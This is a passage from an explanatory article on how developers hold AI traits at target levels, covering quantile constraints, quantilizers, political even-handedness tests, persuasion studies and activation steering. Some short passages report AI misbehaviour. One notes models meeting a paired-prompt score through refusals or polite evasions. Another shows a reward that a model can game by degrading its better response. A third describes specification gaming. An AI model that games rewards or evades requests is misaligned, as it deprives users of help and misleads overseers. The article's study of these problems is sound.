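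A response that describes all four views and the support for each gives everyone the same information. A grader can score this balance in each response, as tests of even-handedness do, so an ordinary reward can train it. Matching shares across samples makes more sense when someone will use the responses together, for example as simulated survey answers or as training data for another model.

Matching a distribution also requires a source for the target shares, and the preferences used to train reward models are a poor one. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. Some of it may also come from raters being wrong. If 30% of raters prefer an answer with an incorrect drug dose, a model that matches their preferences perfectly will give that dose to three in ten users.

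## Aiming at a quantile

A developer can also limit the share of responses that exceed a set level. Suppose a trait's score should stay below 0.5, and a model scores 0.2 in 80% of its responses and 0.9 in the other 20%. The mean is 0.34, so the model satisfies a constraint on the average even though a fifth of its responses are far above the limit.

A constraint on a quantile rules it out. The 95% quantile is the lowest level with at least 95% of responses at or below it, and here that level is 0.9. Requiring the 95% quantile to be at most 0.5 is the same as allowing at most 5% of responses above 0.5.

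Two quantile constraints can keep most scores within a band. If the 5% quantile must be at least 0.4 and the 95% quantile at most 0.6, at least 90% of responses score between 0.4 and 0.6. A target of 0.5 for the median alone would not ensure this, because a model that scores 0 in 49% of responses, 0.5 in 2% and 1 in 49% would meet it.

Quantile constraints don't limit how far the remaining responses stray from the target. A model with 4% of its responses at 0, 4% at 1 and the rest at 0.5 satisfies both constraints. A developer who cares about those extremes can instead limit the average score of the worst 5%, a measure called conditional value at risk. This average is never lower than the quantile, so applying the same limit to it is stricter.

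### The pinball loss

The pinball loss turns finding a quantile into a minimisation problem. Let $x$ be an outcome, $q$ the current estimate of the quantile and $\tau$ the share of outcomes that should lie below it. The loss is

$$\rho_\tau = \begin{cases}\tau\,(x-q) & \text{if } x>q,\\ (1-\tau)(q-x) & \text{if } x\le q.\end{cases}$$

Raising $q$ slightly reduces the loss by $\tau$ per unit for every outcome above it and adds $1-\tau$ per unit for every outcome below. If $F(q)$ is the share of outcomes at or below $q$, the slope of the average loss is

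$$(1-\tau)F(q) - \tau\,(1-F(q)) = F(q)-\tau.$$

The slope is zero exactly when the share below equals $\tau$.

A simple update takes a small step after each outcome. It raises $q$ by $\eta\tau$ if the outcome was above $q$ and lowers it by $\eta(1-\tau)$ otherwise, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a 90% quantile and a step size of 0.01, an outcome above the estimate raises it by 0.009, and an outcome below lowers it by 0.001. The steps balance when there are nine outcomes below the estimate for every one above. The size of the step doesn't depend on how far above the estimate an outcome is, so one extreme outcome can't move the estimate far.

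This update adjusts the estimate $q$ to fit given outcomes. If a developer instead fixes $q$ at a limit and uses the loss as a penalty on responses, training adjusts the responses. When training can only shift them all by the same amount, it settles with a share $\tau$ below the limit. (The earlier absolute-value penalty with an upward pull did this by accident, leaving 40% of responses below the target.) But if training can change each response separately, the penalty is lowest when every response is exactly at the limit. The penalty then removes variety, as other penalties on each response do.

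### Constraining the tail in reinforcement learning

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) puts a Lagrange multiplier on a quantile instead of an average. The paper gives the example of a car choosing between two routes. The first has a lower average cost but a higher chance of a cost above 10. If a cost above 10 is catastrophic, a constraint on the average favours the wrong route.

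A quantile isn't an average over runs, so the usual calculation of which actions to reinforce doesn't apply. Jung and colleagues add a correction to the cost of each step, chosen so that the expected total approximates the quantile. The correction depends on the shape of the tail, which they estimate by fitting a curve to the highest quantiles. Their theory assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

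The tests used three tasks in which a simulated robot moves toward goals and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it touches something it should avoid. The limit was a total cost of 15 per run. An ordinary multiplier held the average cost near 15, but about 35% of runs went over the limit. The quantile version kept the share of runs over the limit close to its target, whether that was 10% or 20%.

A rival method constrained conditional value at risk, which should have been a stricter limit. It met the targets on the simplest task but missed them on the other two, because it modeled costs as a bell curve and so estimated the tail poorly. The ordinary multiplier method earned the most reward, as expected, since it allowed the most high-cost runs.

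When a grader scores a language model's finished responses, there is an easier way to set the same kind of limit. Each response gets a 1 if its score exceeds 0.5 and a 0 if it doesn't. The average of these numbers is the share of responses above 0.5, and an ordinary multiplier can hold that share at 5%. The drawback, as with rare categories of response, is a sparse signal. At a share of 5%, 44% of groups of 16 responses contain none above 0.5.

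Developers can also control the tail after training. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) samples responses from a model until one has a harm score below a calibrated threshold. If a share $p$ of responses to a prompt pass, this takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so most of the sampling goes to difficult prompts. If 90% of responses pass on half of the prompts and 2% pass on the other half, the average is about 26 attempts, even though 46% of first attempts pass.

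### Adaptive conformal inference

A threshold calibrated on old data can become wrong when the data change. Forecasters face this problem when they give a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from past errors. If 90% of earlier forecasts were within 5 units of the truth, the next range extends 5 units above and below the forecast. This works if new cases resemble the old ones, but a financial crisis can make the ranges far too narrow.

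Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate used to set the threshold at step $t$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. The update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the paper's step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits reverse the effect of one miss.

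The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the range becomes infinite and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since its total change is $\gamma$ times the sum of $\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t$, that sum can't grow without limit either. Dividing by the number of steps $T$ shows that the average error rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

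$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{m}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $m$ is the larger of $\alpha_1$ and $1-\alpha_1$.

With the settings above and a starting value of 0.1, the bound is $181/T$, so the miss can be at most 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the ranges more volatile.

The update is integral control, because $\alpha_t$ accumulates past errors. A new threshold affects the error rate immediately, so the update lacks the lag that makes a Lagrange multiplier overshoot. In a simplified case with unchanging data and no noise, Gibbs and Candès show that the error rate approaches its target without crossing it. In practice, random misses and changes in the data still cause swings.

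They measured these swings on stock-market volatility, using the share of correct ranges over 500-day windows. With the adaptive threshold, this share stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each range independently had a 10% chance of being wrong. With a fixed threshold, it moved far from 90%, for example during the 2008 crisis for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The share also swung widely with the adaptive threshold when the researchers measured errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted volatility, because the right threshold then changed too quickly for the update to follow.

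A guarantee about the long-run average allows bad stretches even when it is met exactly, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the standard guarantee. A forecaster could meet a 90% target by giving an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) found milder versions of this behaviour in real forecasts. When forecasting Amazon's share price, coverage (the fraction of ranges that contain the true value) oscillated noticeably around 90%. Raising the step size brought coverage close to the target, but adaptive conformal inference then frequently produced infinite ranges.

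They show that Gibbs and Candès's method is a special case of the pinball update, applied to the rank of each error among past errors. Applying the update directly to the width of the range avoids infinite ranges when errors are bounded. The full PID version is

$$q_{t+1} = \hat q_{t+1} + r_t\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\mathrm{err}_i-\alpha)\right).$$

Here $\hat q_{t+1}$, a forecast of the next threshold, replaces a derivative term, and $r_t$ is a function that reacts more sharply as the sum of past errors grows.

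When a neural network was used to forecast electricity demand, both methods' ranges covered about 90% of outcomes. But adaptive conformal inference gave an infinite range at least a tenth of the time, and its median range was 0.426 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.175 for the PID version. The original forecasts didn't fully capture the daily pattern in demand, so their errors followed a pattern that could be used to forecast the next threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that when errors have no such pattern, forecasting the threshold only adds noise.

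The results for COVID-19 deaths in California were more mixed. The target was 80% coverage, and the official forecasts covered 82% of outcomes overall but only 20% in one ten-week stretch. The PID version raised coverage in that stretch to 70%, but overall coverage rose to 86%, further from the target, and the average range was 37% wider. Summing errors over all time can also hide a recent problem. In a test on Google's share price, coverage oscillated more toward the end of a long series, and the researchers suggest summing only recent errors.

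*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several of these controllers. The controllers adjust a threshold applied to a model's output without changing the model, so they can't improve its responses. They also need the true outcome soon after each prediction. For example, a developer who wanted a safety filter to block exactly 1% of harmless requests would need someone to check which blocked requests were harmless.

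### Quantilizers

Quantiles can also limit how hard an agent searches for a high score. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the same actions. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes this as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for a good enough option.

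The purpose is to limit harm that the utility function leaves out. Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's probability, and $c(a)$ a hidden cost that is never negative. The base probabilities of the top actions add up to $q$, so dividing them by $q$ makes them add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, and

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

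For example, if $q = 0.01$ and the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand under the base distribution and at most one in ten under the quantilizer. The chance is exactly one in ten when every disastrous action is in the top 1%.

A limit on KL divergence does not give the same protection. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a KL divergence of 4.6 from its base distribution. Another policy could stay within the same limit and still raise the probability of one disastrous action from $10^{-30}$ to 5%, as long as it otherwise matched the base distribution.

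The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If ordinary actions already have a substantial expected cost, multiplying it by 100 gives a useless bound. The proof also fails if hidden effects can be very good as well as very bad. The two may cancel out in the base distribution, but selecting the top fraction can keep the bad effects and remove the good ones. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that when hidden rewards have no upper or lower limit, only imitation has a guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey suggests that fully general tasks are of this kind, because human actions can have very large effects later.

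Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. Ten choices with $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely, which matters if the harm comes from the combination. For example, a series of trades might crash a market even though each trade looks normal. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for repeated decisions but assumes that costs are independent.

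Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to move forward without falling. Quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations and beat the maximiser on the real aim in all three games. Only the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ on the hopping task did much better than plain imitation. On the other two games, a hill-climbing car and video pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% was about four, perhaps too few to learn from.

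The fraction $q$ caps a quantilizer's selection pressure, but the resulting trait level also depends on the base distribution, so a quantilizer doesn't hold a trait at a chosen level. Suppose the utility is the trait itself and the base scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer samples from the top 10%, which average about 0.38. If the base mean were 0.4, they would average about 0.58. A developer could instead rank actions by their closeness to 0.5, but the result would still depend on how many base actions are near 0.5.

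### Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use quantiles to make a standard training target computable. The target is hard to compute because the ideal policy under a KL penalty includes a constant, $Z$. FlowRL uses a separate trained network to estimate $Z$. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, estimating it reasonably well without such a network would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

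Their solution is to replace the reward with its quantile $R_q$, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, this quantile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for responses from the reference model, whatever the original rewards looked like. The constant then has an exact value for every prompt:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1).$$

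Each response now has a known target for how much its probability should change:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{R_q(y)}{\beta}-\log Z.$$

Training minimises the squared distance from this target. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best possible response should become 10 times as likely, one at the 90% quantile 3.7 times as likely, and a median one about a fifteenth as likely. IPO similarly sets a finite target for the margin between two responses, but this method needs only one response and its reward.

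Much like a quantilizer, the ideal policy also makes no response more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as the reference model does, so the same proof limits any hidden harm to about $1/\beta$ times the reference model's. This factor is 10 at $\beta = 0.1$, but about 333 at $\beta = 0.003$, the setting that performed best in one of the paper's comparisons. The limit holds only if training reaches the ideal policy.

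The developer can still compute the exact constant after applying another function to the quantile, including one that peaks in the middle. To aim for a trait level of 0.5, the developer would have to find which quantile corresponds to 0.5 on each prompt. If the reference model never reaches 0.5 on a prompt, no quantile corresponds to that level. Matrenok and colleagues report results only for rewards that increase with the quantile, so their experiments don't test aiming for a middle quantile.

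They compared the method with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, which fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward. Each method had 225 training runs. The first four columns show win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, adjusted for response length. The last column shows the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air data | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback data | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air data | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback data | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
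|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% | 20.9% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| Quantile rewards | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

The quantile method did best on Llama, but on Mistral it led by only 0.4 points on one dataset and tied with DPO and SimPO on the other. Without the length adjustment, DPO was slightly ahead of it on Mistral with both datasets. The quantile method's advantage on LeetCode makes sense because the share of tests passed is a graded reward, which DPO and SimPO reduce to a choice of the better of two programs.

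The best Magpie-Air models used a single reference response per prompt, so their quantile could only be 0 or 1. The training responses came from a stronger model and mostly outscored the reference model's anyway. When the reference model wrote the training responses, performance improved steadily as the researchers used more reference responses to estimate the quantile.

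## Setting a stance or a degree of persuasiveness

A developer who trains a model toward a political stance has to choose both the target level and how to measure it. A program can count the words in a response, and an answer key can show whether a model's confidence was justified, but no similar check can show that an answer about abortion should have scored 0.5 instead of 0.4. For persuasiveness, researchers can measure how far a conversation moved someone's opinion, but they can't determine from that how far it should have moved.

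### Three meanings of a neutral stance

A developer who wants a politically neutral model might want it to hold a fixed position, such as the midpoint between two parties' platforms. The developer might instead want it to express no position, so that readers can't tell which side it favours, or to help people on opposite sides equally well.

These aims conflict when users ask for one-sided writing. Suppose one person wants the best case for raising the minimum wage and another wants the best case against it. A stance classifier would score the essays 1 and 0. If the essays are equally good, the model has treated the two sides equally, although each essay is as far as possible from a fixed target of 0.5. A model that had to score 0.5 on every response would need to refuse both requests or fill both essays with objections. If the aim were instead for the model to express no position of its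 own, it could write both essays, as long as it didn't present the arguments as its opinion.

Requiring equal treatment is also stricter than requiring an average of 0.5, because a model that meets the average by arguing for a random side would often give one of these two users the wrong essay.

A fixed position has the further problem that the midpoint moves. It differs between countries, and it changes when the parties do.

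### Paired prompts

A paired-prompt test measures how equally a model treats opposing political views by giving it matching requests from each side and comparing the two responses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories, analysis of evidence and direct questions about the model's opinion.

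Another language model grades each pair of responses on even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing views, and refusals. For even-handedness, it checks whether both responses are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.

The separate measure of refusals matters because a model can treat two sides equally by helping neither. The same problem would arise if a developer trained on the pairs. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the quality of the two responses, and suppose the reward is

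$$s_1 + s_2 - k\,|s_1-s_2|.$$

If the two responses have qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 and $k = 2$, the reward is 0.9. Lowering the better response's quality to 0.6 raises the reward to 1.2. Improving the weaker response to 0.9 would raise it to 1.8, but that may be harder for the model to learn. When $k$ is below 1, making the better response worse never raises the reward.

A model can lean in either direction, but paired prompts reduce this to a single score whose best value is 100%. The score is easy to report but doesn't show the direction of the lean. If 6% of pairs are uneven, conservatives might always get the weaker response, or each side might get it half of the time. A developer who wanted to correct a lean would also need the signed difference, because the size of the error alone doesn't show which way to adjust the model.

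Acknowledging opposing views is less suited to a maximised score. Anthropic labels a higher rate of acknowledgement as better in its later results, but it also says it aims to give the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. An essay with a counterargument after every sentence wouldn't do that. The right amount of qualification is somewhere between none and that much, and depends on the request.

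### Anthropic's results

In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models for even-handedness, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of responses, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%.

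The models weren't all tested under quite the same conditions. Four ran with their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so this difference may explain part of the gap between GPT-5 and the Claude models.

The choice of grader also mattered, though less than one might expect. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But graders that usually agree can still share a bias or differ systematically on one kind of response. *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix* reports GPT-5's grading of a subsample of 250 prompts, in which the largest disagreement was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one of them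 sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. How even-handed Llama 4 appears therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts a polite evasion as equal treatment.

The score also depends on how strict the rubric is. Anthropic notes that adding requirements makes any model less likely to pass. If a pair had to pass five independent checks and a model passed each one 98% of the time, its overall score would be about 90%. A score of 94% therefore partly reflects the rubric, and a developer couldn't use it as a target on another test.

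The scores have since risen.

| Published | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, no system prompt | 94.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

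The April figures come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) and the September ones from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. The rise from 94.9% to 98.3% means that uneven pairs fell from about 69 to about 23 out of 1,350. The gain came mainly from requests for funny stories that argue for a political position and requests to convince the user of something. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, so the gain didn't come from declining more often.

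The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, reports the October figure in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site also ran its own small test on Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and two models from other companies, using a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge found the two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the 36 prompt pairs. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so the test can't confirm a figure as high as 99%.

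### OpenAI's bias score

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics, with five questions on each: one neutral, one mildly slanted in each direction and one emotionally charged in each direction. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each response individually on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

The score combines five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a good reason. Scoring amplification catches bias that comparing answers to users on opposite sides can miss. A model that enthusiastically tells every user that the other party is ruining the country treats both sides equally, but both answers are biased.

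OpenAI gives worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30% compared with earlier models. Responses to neutral and mildly slanted questions were close to objective. Bias was moderate on charged questions, and strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect. This could mean that the models lean left, that they are more likely to echo left-wing language, or that the liberal questions were more provocative. The two charged questions on a topic often differ in more than their political direction.

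OpenAI's staff also wrote reference responses to show what an objective answer looks like, and these didn't score zero either. If the best available answers score slightly above zero, training a model to score zero would move it away from them and toward whatever answers the grader happens to score lowest. The reference responses' score would therefore be a better training target than zero.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of bias. This share is very small partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and found that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share of ChatGPT responses were similar, up to about 0.2% of the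 political ones would show signs of bias under OpenAI's estimate, which is still low. Direct requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations.

### What the companies disclose about training

OpenAI wrote that it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models, but it described no training method. Anthropic has disclosed more about its method, character training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that better match written descriptions of traits. Anthropic published several of these descriptions, which it has used since early 2024. In one, the model answers so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. In another, it respects traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views, and in a third, it does not use rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

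These descriptions set a target in words instead of numbers. The first sets it at no visible position, the second at balance between two sides, and "unduly" implies that some influence is acceptable but doesn't specify how much. The model that judges closeness to the trait has to turn each phrase into a level. Anthropic calls the process experimental and hasn't published the trait weights, the reward formula or a comparison between models trained with and without the traits. The even-handedness scores therefore measure the finished models' behaviour, but not how much of it comes from character training.

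Anthropic also includes instructions to be even-handed in the system prompt for every conversation on its own app, and it found that they can make a substantial difference. Mythos 5.1's score of 98.3% without a system prompt is therefore better evidence that training produced the behaviour, though other parts of training may have contributed.

### Is there a neutral definition of neutrality?

Critics can object that building these tests requires political judgement at every step. Somebody has to choose the topics, decide which requests mirror each other and find neutral wording. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so somebody also has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. It would be a serious error to treat the claim that vaccines cause autism and the claim that they don't as equals, but probably not to treat two views on the right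 level of immigration that way. Many disputes are about which of these two cases an issue resembles.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes a philosophical version of this argument. It argues that complete neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable. But it borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can come in degrees, and proposes ways to approximate it, such as presenting a range of reasonable views or being open about a model's leanings.

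Anthropic accepts much of the objection, conceding that there is no agreed definition of political bias or consensus on how to measure it, and that other measures might give quite different results. In response, it publishes the prompts and the grader's instructions so that others can repeat the test or change it. This works well for failures that people with very different ideas of neutrality can agree on, such as a model writing a joke about one party's senators but refusing to write one about the other's. A published test can find such cases and show whether training reduced them.

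This measure can't show that the remaining slant is neutral, and a different measure may give a different result. Harrison (2025) reports on research by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors, who studied how users perceive models' answers. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in several popular models. Many of those models could take a more neutral stance when prompted, and more users trusted the result. A developer who wanted users to perceive no slant might therefore need to move a model to the right, even if it already treated mirror-image requests equally. Perceived slant is also an imperfect measure, because accurate answers can seem slanted to people who are wrong about the facts.

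The companies that choose these measures are under political pressure. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of its test to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's framework reflects the company's own definitions and mainly covers English and the United States. OpenAI held feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum, and Anthropic is working with three outside organisations on a review that includes political conversations.

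Developers can also leave part of the choice to customers. Businesses that use Claude through its API can configure it to reflect their own perspective, within Anthropic's usage policy. A political party's campaign tool could have a different target stance from a public library's help desk, and equal treatment would be the wrong aim for the campaign tool.

### Measuring persuasion

Researchers usually measure persuasion with an experiment in which people rate their agreement with a claim before and after talking to a model, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between these people and a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Researchers can also measure what people do, such as how much they donate.

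*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The effect also depends heavily on the circumstances. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. No single number can therefore describe how persuasive a model is, and a target for open debates would be a poor guide to covert influence in everyday chats.

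The right level also depends on the request. A developer would need a high target when someone asks for a persuasive essay and a low one when someone asks how a tax works. Writing the essay well for only one side counts as a failure on Anthropic's test. The developer would also need to decide whether the effect should be smaller when the evidence is weak.

Researchers have previously trained models to be more persuasive without setting a target level. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that this kind of training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, while changes to the prompt increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

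Measuring the persuasive effect precisely enough to hold it at a middle level would take many participants. If people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, estimating the average effect to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 people in each of the two groups. Checking the level ten times during a training run would take about 60,000.

Simulated people are cheaper than real ones, but the results are harder to interpret. Anthropic used them to test whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. A version of the model without safety training scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and the targets weren't human. A developer who trained toward a middle level on simulated people would face the same doubt,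 since a model that shifts their opinions by 5 points on average might shift real people's by 1 or 15.

### Training a model to accept good persuasion and resist bad

Researchers have also studied how easily arguments persuade the model itself. A model can err by never changing its answer, even when given a valid correction, or by always changing it, even when given misinformation. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) addresses both errors.

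In one study, models discussed questions with known answers in branching conversations. A change from a right answer to a wrong one counted as bad persuasion, and a change from wrong to right counted as good persuasion. The models were then given preference training that favoured replies leading toward right answers, whether that meant resisting persuasion or accepting it.

Training models only to resist persuasion made them worse at accepting corrections, and training them only to accept it made them easier to mislead. Training them to do both worked best on a mix of cases, some calling for resistance and others for acceptance. It also helped teams of a stronger and a weaker model. Before training, a team's result depended a lot on which model spoke first. Afterwards, the stronger model more reliably improved the weaker one's answers.

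This training teaches a model when to give way, rather than how often to do so on average. A model that accepted half of all challenges at random would be in the middle of the scale but still wrong half of the time. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could avoid this because they had an answer key that gave the right response in each case. A political argument has no answer key, so somebody would have to judge which response is right.

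### Turning a trait up or down inside the model

Activation steering sets the strength of a trait while the model is running, without retraining it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, then add some of it at every step:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

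Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive strength increases the trait and a negative one reduces it.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such directions. They started with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and had a model answer the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. The direction is the difference between the average activations for responses that show the trait and those that don't. On two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, adding more of the direction generally produced more of the trait, as scored by another language model. Strong steering could damage the models' general abilities.

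Equal increases in strength don't change a trait's frequency by equal amounts. Suppose a trait appears in 5% of responses and each unit of strength raises its log-odds by 1. Over the next five units, the share rises to 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and 89%. The third unit adds 23 percentage points, about three times as much as the first. A developer who wants 50% would have to measure the trait's frequency at several strengths, and repeat the measurements for another trait or model.

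A steering strength that gives the right average level may give the wrong level on particular prompts. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of steering differed greatly between inputs, and on some it moved behaviour in the opposite direction. A single KL penalty has a similar problem, since it leaves prompts at different levels if they started at different levels.

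Chen and colleagues also used the same directions during training. Some training data makes a model more sycophantic as a side effect. If the developer adds the sycophancy direction while training on this data, the model can fit the data with a smaller shift toward sycophancy in its weights. The developer then removes the added direction after training. In their experiments, this limited the unwanted change and usually did less damage to general abilities than steering the finished model away from the trait. The method offsets a known shift but doesn't set the trait to a chosen level, so the developer still has to check the trait's final level.

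### Does a trained level hold on new prompts?

A developer can train and test on only a small part of what users will ask. Anthropic's test covers single replies to short prompts, mostly about US politics. A model could pass it and still drift toward one side over a long conversation, or treat the parties of another country unequally. In OpenAI's results, models that were nearly objective on mildly worded questions became moderately biased on charged ones.

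Research on other traits suggests that the content of the training matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models and tested them in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas was less similar to the test, yet it cut the model's misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

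For stance, this is a reason to be careful with published prompt pairs. If a developer trained on similar pairs, the even-handedness score could rise without any change in other political conversations. Training on the reasons for treating people fairly might carry over better. But Kutasov and colleagues studied misbehaviour, where the best level is zero, and a model can generalise "don't do this" without learning how much of something to do in a new situation.

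Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training improved results only on the test it resembled, so the two accounts are compatible. A developer who sets a target stance therefore needs to measure it on kinds of conversation not used in training, including long ones and ones about other countries.

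## Overshoot from one model release to the next

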